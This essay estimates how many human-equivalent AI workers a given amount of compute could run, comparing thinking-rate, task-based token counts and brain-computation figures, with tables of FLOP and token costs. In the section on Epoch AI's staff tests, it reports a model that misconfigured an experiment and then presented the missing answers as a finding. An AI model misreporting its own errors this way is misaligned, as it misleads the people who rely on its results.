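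Other research on inner speech points to a lower rate. *The ConDialInt Model* describes a theory that inner speech ranges from "expanded", with the grammar and sounds of a spoken conversation, to "condensed", with much of that missing. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 young adults to make up sentences and time themselves saying them aloud and in their heads. The silent sentences were only slightly faster. The difference presumably came from not having to move the tongue or lips.

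Inner speech in full sentences therefore seems to be not much faster than ordinary talking, which is less than half of 380 words a minute. The study was small, and the participants timed themselves, which the researchers wanted to check against physical measurements. The result is compatible with Korba's 4,200 words a minute, because that figure counts the words needed to write a thought out in full rather than the words people hear in their heads. So "the speed of inner speech" could be anything from under 200 words a minute to over 4,000, depending on what you count.

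Turning words into tokens adds a smaller error. Steinhardt uses the standard ratio of four tokens to three words, but suspects two tokens per word may be more realistic. At that ratio, 380 words a minute would be 12.7 tokens per second instead of 8.4.

### Davidson's count of GPT-4s

In 2023 Davidson used a rate of 10 tokens per second to work out how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. He didn't know how many chips the company had, so he started from the number it must have used to train the model.

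- Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If that took 115 days, the chips were delivering 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and after training they could run the model instead.
- Under a rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 3 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for 5 × 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens.
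- Running a model of that size takes two FLOP per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP per token.
- The chips could therefore process 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12, or 3 million tokens per second.
- At 10 tokens per second each, that makes 300,000 copies, and each copy takes 10^13 FLOP/s.

According to leaked details on the web page *GPT 4*, GPT-4 actually uses only about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters on each token, or 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, so the training compute was nearer 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These two corrections partly offset each other, so the count rises only to about 390,000.

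This is less of a coincidence than it looks, because the size of the model cancels out. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running, so chips that can train on one trillion tokens in a given time can write three trillion in the same time. The number of copies is

**3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per worker)**

A bigger model takes more computing power to run per worker, but it also takes more chips to train, so the number of workers those chips could run rises with the amount of training text rather than the size of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. If that also took 115 days, the same chips could run about a million copies at 10 tokens per second.

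Davidson extended his estimate by assuming that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. That gives 3 million copies of the next model and 30 million of the one after. Steinhardt used the same reasoning with his figure of 380 words a minute for thinking speed. GPT-3's training compute is enough for about 3,400 years of non-stop thinking at that speed. He forecast 1.8 million years for a leading model in 2030, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million.

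Chips do more useful work per second in training than when answering users, but these counts assume the same speed for both, which is their weak point. Dean puts utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work, at 35% for the main part of training and 10% for serving users. With those figures, Davidson's estimate falls from 300,000 copies to about 86,000.

### Larger forecasts, and the difference between copies and workers

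Aschenbrenner expected far more workers than Davidson, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do almost any remote job. Much of the difference arises because Davidson assumed that the compute per token would rise as models grew, while Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost per token would stay roughly flat. He pointed out that GPT-4 was cheaper to use than GPT-3 had been at its release. On his assumption, ten times the compute could run ten times as many workers.

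Dean's forecast, written in April 2025, describes a leading AI company in 2027 that uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. In the first quarter, the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each. That is 69 million tokens per second, equivalent to about 5 million workers if each worker thinks at 10 words per second. By the last quarter, it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each, equivalent to 19 million workers. Dean's summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 50 million workers.

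Dean imagines models equivalent to 10 trillion active parameters early in the year and 2 trillion by the end. Running one worker at human speed would take about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the larger model and 5 × 10^13 on the smaller. Both are far more than a worker needs on Kimi K3, even though he assumes a word rate only about 60% higher than Epoch AI's.

Speed is easy to count twice in forecasts like these. In his work on AI takeoff, Davidson lists three advantages that AI workers would have over people: they don't sleep (a factor of three), they are better motivated (a factor of two) and they think faster (a factor of ten). But dividing a fleet's tokens by a human rate already counts a copy that runs ten times as fast as a person as ten workers, and multiplying by ten again would make it a hundred. The factor for motivation is a guess, and it could easily be cancelled by the odd habits of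 AI systems, such as pursuing a dead end that a person would abandon.

### The requirement on current models

Epoch AI's rate gives the following requirement for one worker on GPT-5:

**8.4 tokens per second × 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token = about 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s**

An H100 at 10% utilisation delivers about 2 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, so each chip in a large fleet could support roughly 40 to 230 workers.

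The open models of 2026 allow a more exact calculation, because their developers publish the number of active parameters. Running a worker at 8.4 tokens per second takes 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s on Kimi K3 and 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The strongest closed models could be much larger, but even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, a sixtieth of the usual brain-based figure.

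Epoch AI's researchers put their central estimate of GPT-5's output at 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by 240,000 tokens per person gives about 80 million workers. Aschenbrenner's rate would give about 400 million and Davidson's about 50 million. Epoch AI's researchers published a figure of 7 million instead, because they also account for the tokens that AI agents actually use.

### Thinking without words

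Much of people's inner experience isn't verbal. In one kind of study, volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random, and they report what they were experiencing when it did. Inner speech is present about a quarter of the time, according to Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for a quarter of the working day gets through about 61,000 tokens, close to Aschenbrenner's rate, instead of 240,000.

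People also differ in how much inner speech they have, from nearly constant to none, Nedergaard and Lupyan report. They compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot, and those with little did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words. Some people who report none may not notice it, as Mount Royal University points out. Still, if we took the thinking rate literally, somebody with no inner voice would need hardly any compute to replace. That is absurd, because a mechanic who pictures how a part fits is working even if he isn't thinking in words.

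A defender can reply that the rate doesn't have to describe what happens in anyone's head. A language model works in tokens whether or not people think in words, so the estimate depends on how many tokens the model needs, and human speech provides only a first guess. I find this reply convincing, but if the rate only converts human work into tokens, we can't learn it from psychology, and studying inner speech more carefully wouldn't improve the estimate much.

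The other defence is that the exact rate matters less than it seems. The rates in the table span a factor of about 11, while Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000. Davidson also picked a rate on the high side so that leaving out some kinds of thought would be less likely to inflate his count of workers.

### What a model's token is worth

The more serious problem is that a token from a model may represent more or less work than a token of human thought.

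A translator might spend an hour on a difficult passage of 400 words. At 380 words a minute, an hour of thought comes to about 30,000 tokens, but a model that translates the passage directly reads and writes only about 1,100 tokens. Epoch AI's researchers give translation as an example of a task where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. For debugging software it needs more, typically using well over 30,000 tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour.

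Steinhardt noticed the same problem when he compared speeds. A model's words are often finished work, such as code or an argument with references, and people take much longer to produce finished work than to think the same number of words. But models are also wordy, so each word may accomplish less. He suggests thinking of a fast model as a "sped-up worker" with an unfamiliar mix of skills rather than as a sped-up human.

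Some forecasters correct for this with a term called capabilities per token. It is 1 if a model's token does as much work as a human one, 0.1 if the model needs ten times as many tokens, and more than 1 for tasks like the translation above. The requirement becomes

**human tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ capabilities per token**

Starting from Epoch AI's thinking speed, and running the work on Kimi K3, the correction has these effects:

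| Capabilities per token | Tokens needed, compared with a person | Tokens for a day of human work | FLOP/s per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 240,000 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 10 times as many | 2.4 million | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 24 million | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 240 million | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 2.4 billion | 1.8 × 10^16 |

At 0.001, the model might do everything a person does, such as looking up facts, making notes and drafting a report, but far less efficiently. It would make mistakes that it had to go back and fix, or spend hours on parts of the job that don't matter. The requirement would then be higher than the usual brain-based figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the estimate of 80 million workers would fall to 80,000.

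The values in the table are illustrations, not measurements, and the right value depends on both the job and the model. A smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token and is less capable per token, but it can often get the same result by thinking for longer. Switching to a model with a tenth of the parameters saves no compute if it needs ten times as many tokens. The only way to find the right value for a particular model and job is to have the model do the job and count the tokens.

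## The task-based estimate: what agents spend on an hour of human work

The task-based estimate compares agents' token logs with the time people take on the same tasks:

**tokens per human hour = tokens the agent uses ÷ hours the task takes a person**

Multiplying the tokens an agent uses per hour of human work by the FLOP per token, then dividing by 3,600 seconds, gives the FLOP/s for one worker, regardless of how fast the agent runs. If an agent fixes a bug with 600,000 tokens and programmers typically need two hours to fix it, the agent uses 300,000 tokens per human hour, or 83 per second. Matching one worker with Kimi K3 would then take 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

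The log records everything the agent does, including reading files, running tests and trying ideas that fail, so we don't have to guess how much thinking a token represents. But the method works only for tasks that an agent can finish and that people have been timed doing.

### Timing the people

The best-known timings of how long people take to do tasks given to AI agents come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do without help. METR uses the timings to work out each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes.

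METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and times them. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's duration is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. For times of one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 3.3. Where good timings are missing, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

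Each model then attempts every task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. That makes about 1,000 runs per model, each with a token count and the time the task takes a human. But the set has few long tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so these data are of little use for a job that takes a person a week.

### GPT-5's tokens per hour

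In October 2025, Epoch AI used these results to estimate that GPT-5 typically spends 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the 240,000 in the thinking-rate estimate.

The range is 28 to 280 tokens per second. At 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, an AI equal to one worker needs between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The top of that range is 60 times the bottom because the token counts vary by a factor of ten and the guess at GPT-5's size varies by a factor of six.

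Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens by this requirement gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this range with the thinking-rate estimate of 80 million to reach its published figure of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It included the thinking rate to avoid relying too heavily on software tasks.

### The dispute over tokens per workday

In 2026 a forecaster arrived at very different numbers while estimating how much electricity AI would use if it did the work of a large part of the human workforce. The first version of the forecast used a central estimate of about 140 million tokens per workday, within a range of 40 to 1,300 million.

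A reader objected that real office work took far less. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had published what it spent on agents for jobs that would have taken its analysts one to 20 hours, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards, building financial models and going through company earnings. By the reader's rough count, eight hours of an analyst's work cost $7 to $30 on Claude Opus 4.7. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it actually paid an average of about $1 per million tokens, so a workday took 7 to 30 million tokens.

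The forecaster accepted the point and cut the central estimate to around 10 million tokens and the assumed price from $5 to $1 per million. These changes reduced the cost of an AI workday from $700 to about $10, and the electricity estimate fell with it. In the revised model, AI doing the work of a billion people would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, around 15% of the world's current electricity consumption.

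The SemiAnalysis figures are better evidence for everyday office work than a benchmark, because the firm was paying for the tokens and wanted to use the results. But they come from a handful of jobs that the firm chose, and companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures. The reader also suspected that work needing judgment or a lot of background knowledge would take many more tokens than routine analysis. The revised forecast's range, which goes up to about 100 million tokens a day, allows for this.

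### New text and reread text

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as a token. At each step of an agent's work, the model receives the whole record of the job so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. It then writes a short next action, and the record gets a little longer.

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps the record holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has taken in about 5 million, because each step feeds it the whole record again. A job eight times as long adds eight times as much new text, 800,000 tokens, but the model takes in 64 times as much, about 320 million. In practice agents summarise or discard old material to reduce this total. Still, one eight-hour task can use many more tokens than eight one-hour tasks, even if the agent generates no more new text.

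Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* Agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as models that only chat or reason about code. Smith (2026) explains in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that most of the expense came from what the agents read.

Rereading is cheap because the provider stores its results from processing the text the first time, which is called caching. SemiAnalysis's coding agents took in about 300 tokens for every one they wrote, and more than 90% of that input came from the cache. Opus 4.7's list prices were $25 per million tokens of output, $5 for new input and $0.50 for cached input. For every 301 tokens, then:

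- 270 tokens of cached input at $0.50 per million make up 44% of the bill.
- 30 tokens of new input at $5 make up 48%.
- The single token of output, at $25, makes up 8%.

The average is $1.03 per million, very close to the $0.99 that SemiAnalysis reports.

We can apply the same mix to the 7 to 30 million tokens in an analyst's workday, although SemiAnalysis measured that mix on coding. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 4.7, so the last column of this table uses Kimi K3 and assumes two FLOP per active parameter for every token counted.

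| What is counted | Tokens per human hour | Tokens per workday | FLOP/s on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on software tasks (Epoch AI) | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.8 to 8 million | 6 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^13 |
| Energy forecast, first version | 5 to 160 million | 40 to 1,300 million | 3 × 10^14 to 9 × 10^15 |
| Analysts' work, all tokens | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 7 to 30 million | 5 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 |
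| Analysts' work, new input and output | 90,000 to 390,000 | 0.7 to 3.1 million | 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 |
| Analysts' work, output only | 3,000 to 12,000 | 23,000 to 100,000 | 2 × 10^11 to 7 × 10^11 |

The row for new input and output is the best guide to how much arithmetic the work takes. New input counts in full because the model uses about as many FLOP to read a token as to write one. The row leaves out cached input because the model doesn't run that text through its parameters again. The model still compares each new token with the cached text, so the true figure is somewhat higher than the one in the table, especially on long jobs.

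By this count, the analysts' agents fall at the lower end of the range for GPT-5. The agreement is encouraging but loose. METR's public data gives one token total per run, without separating reading from writing, so nobody outside METR can remove the reread text from the GPT-5 figures to count both sets of tokens the same way.

The figures in the output row are surprisingly low. An agent doing a day of analysis writes about as much as a person could type in one to three days, which is less than half of what a person is estimated to think in a day.

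### Agent-hours are not worker-hours

Some of the most detailed spending figures for 2026 come from AI research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and a properly trained strong model. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, with 800 hours of combined running time.

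The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this covers both the agents' tokens and the training of models in their experiments, so we can't convert it into a token count.

An agent-hour is an hour of one agent running, however much it gets done, so it is not equivalent to a worker-hour. To convert between them, we would need to know how long people would take to reach 0.97, but the two researchers stopped at 0.23. The agents also had the researchers' code to build on, so their result includes some human work.

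The value of the agents' work is also uncertain. Anthropic chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective score. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small models. Inference alone cost about $4 an hour per agent. If the tokens averaged $1 per million, as SemiAnalysis's did, each agent processed about 4 million an hour, most of them presumably from text it was rereading.

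For a human comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours of searching. With five agents running at once, that could mean up to 32 agent-hours, or about $130 of inference, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's day.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while each team of agents scored about 150 methods and kept the best, whose score was partly due to luck. The $4 also excludes the cost of the chip that trained a model for half an hour on every attempt. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

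### What extra spending buys

An agent's token count also depends on how many tokens its operators let it use. METR (2026) describes setting the token limit in its time-horizon tests high enough that the success rate stops rising. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but efficiency is better measured by the fewest tokens an agent needs to reach a fixed score.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord tries to estimate the cost of extra performance from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against spending. He calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the spending needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. At their most economical points, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer.

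Models cost much more per hour when they worked at the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes but $120 an hour at two hours. A task less than three times as long thus cost nearly 25 times as much, $240 instead of about $10. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than the human did.

These hourly costs are probably much too high. Ord notes that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, more expensive model. Dividing the chart's spending by the horizon also inflates the result, because that spending is the most an agent may use on any one task. A generous limit raises the horizon largely by allowing a few successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so this method counts the budget for a much longer task as the cost of a two-hour one.

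A later analysis of the individual runs avoided this by adding up what the agents used. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a human one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. That buys 130,000 tokens at GPT-5's output price of $10 per million, or more if some of them were cheaper input tokens. This is towards the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Recent models solved tasks near their horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that share hadn't risen as horizons grew. So the cost per hour of human work has stayed fairly steady from one model to the next, even though the last bit of performance from any single model is expensive.

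METR (2026) has since proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent is better value than the human only on budgets below that point.

As a trial, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that cutting another 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then had agents work on the same code in six runs, each with a budget of around $10,000.

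GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys a 1.3% improvement. Opus 4.8 had therefore made most of its gain by the time it had spent $3,300, and the remaining two thirds of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points.

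A gain of 1.5% equals about 24 hours of human work. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which leaves $1,000 to $3,000 for tokens, or roughly $40 to $125 per human hour. Epoch AI's figure for ordinary programming tasks was $1 to $10. METR thinks a more economical setup would have cost much less, and The Decoder notes that the trial omitted several newer models. Even so, an hour of human work on a problem that experts have already studied closely seems to cost an agent far more than an hour of routine debugging. The experiments also need their own chips, which a token count doesn't include.

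### Failures, checking and tidy tasks

Most of these figures divide the cost of a success by the time a person would have taken. An employer also pays for the failures and for somebody to tell the two apart. If each attempt uses T tokens on a task worth H human hours, succeeds with probability p, and takes a person C hours to check, then

**tokens per hour of labour saved = T ÷ (p × H − C)**

If an agent uses 500,000 tokens per attempt at a one-hour task, always succeeds and needs no checking, it uses 500,000 tokens per hour of human labour saved. If it succeeds half the time and each attempt takes 15 minutes to check, the figure rises to 2 million. If each attempt takes half an hour to check, checking takes an average of one hour per success, so the agent saves no labour.

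An employer can avoid some of this waste by learning which tasks to give the agent. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. Using it only for the tasks it always completes removes most of the wasted tokens, but someone still has to do the others. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

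The estimates of human time also have errors. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, and METR thinks its durations are probably too long for someone who already knows it. If an experienced employee would take 20 minutes on a task that took a contractor an hour, the agent needs three times as many tokens to match an hour of the employee's work as to match an hour of the contractor's. Leaving out the contractors' failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes the durations too short, since people also spend hours on work that fails.

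Test tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite end, while most work involves other people and goals that no program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The token count for a passed test may therefore be for work that an employer would reject.

### Where no amount of compute yields a worker

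Staff at Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do their jobs. They gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standard they expect of employees.

 

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the October round as "not yet". The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that a failed task because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a colleague had submitted it.

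The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it was asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do.

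Newer models also fall short. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, and none met the employee standard.

The task-based method gives no estimate for these tasks, because the agents used many tokens but completed no human work to divide those tokens by. An agent that scored 65% may need more than about half as much compute again to finish, since the missing part may be the hardest. More tokens might not help at all, because a model that mistakes its own error for a discovery can use any number of them building on it.

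The output can still save time if a person repairs it, and the limit moves as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. A single short run can now replace a person on that one task, which no amount of compute could do before.

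## Why the estimates disagree

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, October 2025) estimates how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run and compares the result with a brain-based count for the same chips. It puts the chips' useful work at about 10^25 FLOP a day and GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers then depends on how much one worker requires.

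### One set of chips, several headcounts

Epoch AI combined an estimate of 80 million workers, based on the thinking rate, with one of 2.4 to 24 million, based on software tasks. The resulting median is 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. This median is close to the middle of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale, so the thinking rate seems to have raised the top of the interval more than it moved the median.

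For the brain-based count, Epoch AI divided the same 10^25 FLOP by the usual 10^15 FLOP/s and got about 100,000 workers. It described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate was 7 million, which is only 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of about 50 million. The article's one-line summary gives "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may come from an earlier draft with a higher estimate.

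The token-based count also assumes an eight-hour working day, while the brain-based count assumes 24 hours. In eight hours, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP is enough for about 350,000 workdays. Using eight hours for both reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

We can also turn the median into a requirement. If 7 million workers share 10^25 FLOP, each gets 1.4 × 10^18 a day, or about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s over eight hours. This table does the same for the other estimates, with eight-hour days throughout:

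| Method | Workers on OpenAI's chips | FLOP/s per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking rate | 80 million | 4 × 10^12 |
| Software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million | 1.4 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Epoch AI's median | 7 million | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, usual figure | 350,000 | 10^15 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | 3,500 to 35 million | 10^13 to 10^17 |

The median requirement is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and the brain-based count of 350,000 is just below Epoch AI's interval. The methods give different most likely values, but each is uncertain enough that the other could be right.

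The figure of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s may be too high. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by 19 trillion tokens gives 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, near the top of the range of 1 to 6 × 10^11 that Epoch AI's researchers guessed for GPT-5. If the model is at the low end of that range, the same tokens take about 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, a hundredth of the usual estimate for the brain.

OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Buying more chips raises every estimate of how many AI workers can run by the same factor, so the ratio between the estimates stays the same.

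Whether a factor of 20 matters depends on the question. Either 350,000 or seven million workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce, though seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. For AI research, both numbers are large, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees between them. The brain-based count falls below 10,000 only if each AI worker needs more than about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

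Headcounts can also differ by more than this for reasons unrelated to brains. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives about 6.8 million AI workers for the entire world, roughly what Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone. It defines a worker as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day. The agents that did a day of analysts' work for SemiAnalysis wrote only 23,000 to 100,000 tokens. At that rate, the same total number of tokens would equal the output of 200 to 850 million workers, at least on routine analysis.

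### Reasons to expect a brain's worth of computation

The brain-based estimate depends mainly on whether an AI that does a person's job should need as much computation as the person's brain. One reason to think so is that evolution has had a very long time to make brains efficient. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that engineers still have trouble matching muscles and photosynthesis, and ask why the first human-level AI systems should be more efficient than a brain.

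This argument is stronger for energy than for arithmetic. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an H100 uses up to 700. An AI worker that needs 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s would take up a quarter of an H100 at 10% utilisation, and so use about 175 watts before cooling. The brain clearly uses less power, but this would be true whether it did the equivalent of 10^13 or 10^17 operations a second.

A better reason is that current models lack some of the skills a job requires, and those skills may take a lot of computation. The computer scientist Boaz Barak described several of them in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* in 2022. An employee has to remember what happened yesterday and last year, whereas GPT-3 could take in about three pages of text. An employee also has to be reliable over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without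 a mistake.

Barak estimated how many tokens an hour an AI would need to match one human worker. He started with ordinary speech, which comes to about 10,000 tokens an hour. He then allowed for unspoken reasoning and for making perhaps 10 to 100 attempts at each step and choosing the best. This raised his estimate to between 100,000 and 1 million tokens an hour. Epoch AI later arrived at the same range for GPT-5 on software tasks.

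He also thought the model might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, his figures imply 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s per worker, which is about as much computing power as a brain has, or more. By comparison, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters per token. His guess about tokens has been fairly accurate for the tasks that agents can finish, but nobody knows how large a model has to be to do a whole job.

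OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of a human researcher, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, but agents still need help on long tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Better training might remove the need for help without increasing the computing power needed to run the models. Removing it might also take much larger models or far more tokens.

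Brains also learn while they work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology. He says a radiologist needs to see only one example of a rare condition to recognise it in future. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can keep notes but doesn't change the way a brain does.

Updating the model's weights on everything it reads, as in training, would only triple the requirement, from 5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The model may also learn less from each example than a person does, which is the larger worry. If it needed to practise a thousand times to learn what a radiologist learns from one scan, learning the job could take far more computation than doing it.

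### Reasons to expect much less

A brain has to run a body as well as do a job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of a call-centre worker, whose brain keeps handling vision, smell and athletic reflexes while she talks on the phone. An AI doing her job could leave all of that out. It would also start from words, which her brain has to extract from sound.

But leaving out the body probably can't explain the whole gap. To reduce 10^15 FLOP/s to 5 × 10^13, the job would have to use only 5% of the brain. Even if half of the brain handled vision, leaving vision out would only halve the requirement. The rest of the reduction would have to come from doing the same work in a different way.

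Some tasks need far less computation than a brain uses to do them. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions. A person who takes five minutes to do it uses 3 × 10^17 FLOP, at the usual estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. Almost all of that computation goes to something other than the arithmetic, because brains didn't evolve to do long multiplication.

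Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that giving a computer a one-year-old's perception and mobility was much harder than making it good at draughts or intelligence tests (quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*).

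If that pattern holds, the brain figure is a better guide to some jobs than to others. A plumber relies on abilities that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, so matching a plumber may take a large share of a brain's computation. Bookkeeping is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it, so a machine may need much less computation to do it. However, "AI as Normal Technology" questions the paradox, and it would be risky to use the paradox to predict how much computing power a particular job needs.

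The best evidence for a low requirement comes from tasks that agents already do. For those tasks, we can estimate the computing power from the number of tokens the agent uses, without relying on estimates of the brain's computation. If an agent fixes a software bug using 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, then 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for that bug, however much computation a programmer's brain would use. The brain figure is still useful for tasks that no agent can finish, because there is no successful run whose tokens we could count.

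### The case for 10^20 FLOP/s or more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain does far more computation than the usual figure suggests. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. In a paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, they estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labor by 2043. Their estimate was that low partly because they gave only a 16% chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour.

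They started from the 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s used by Carlsmith and Cotra and raised it by a factor of 100,000, in two steps:

- **A thousandfold for complexity.** A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, which they thought would be unnecessary if all it did was store one number. They also cited the study by Beniaguev and colleagues, in which an artificial network needed about 1,000 units to predict the output of one neuron.
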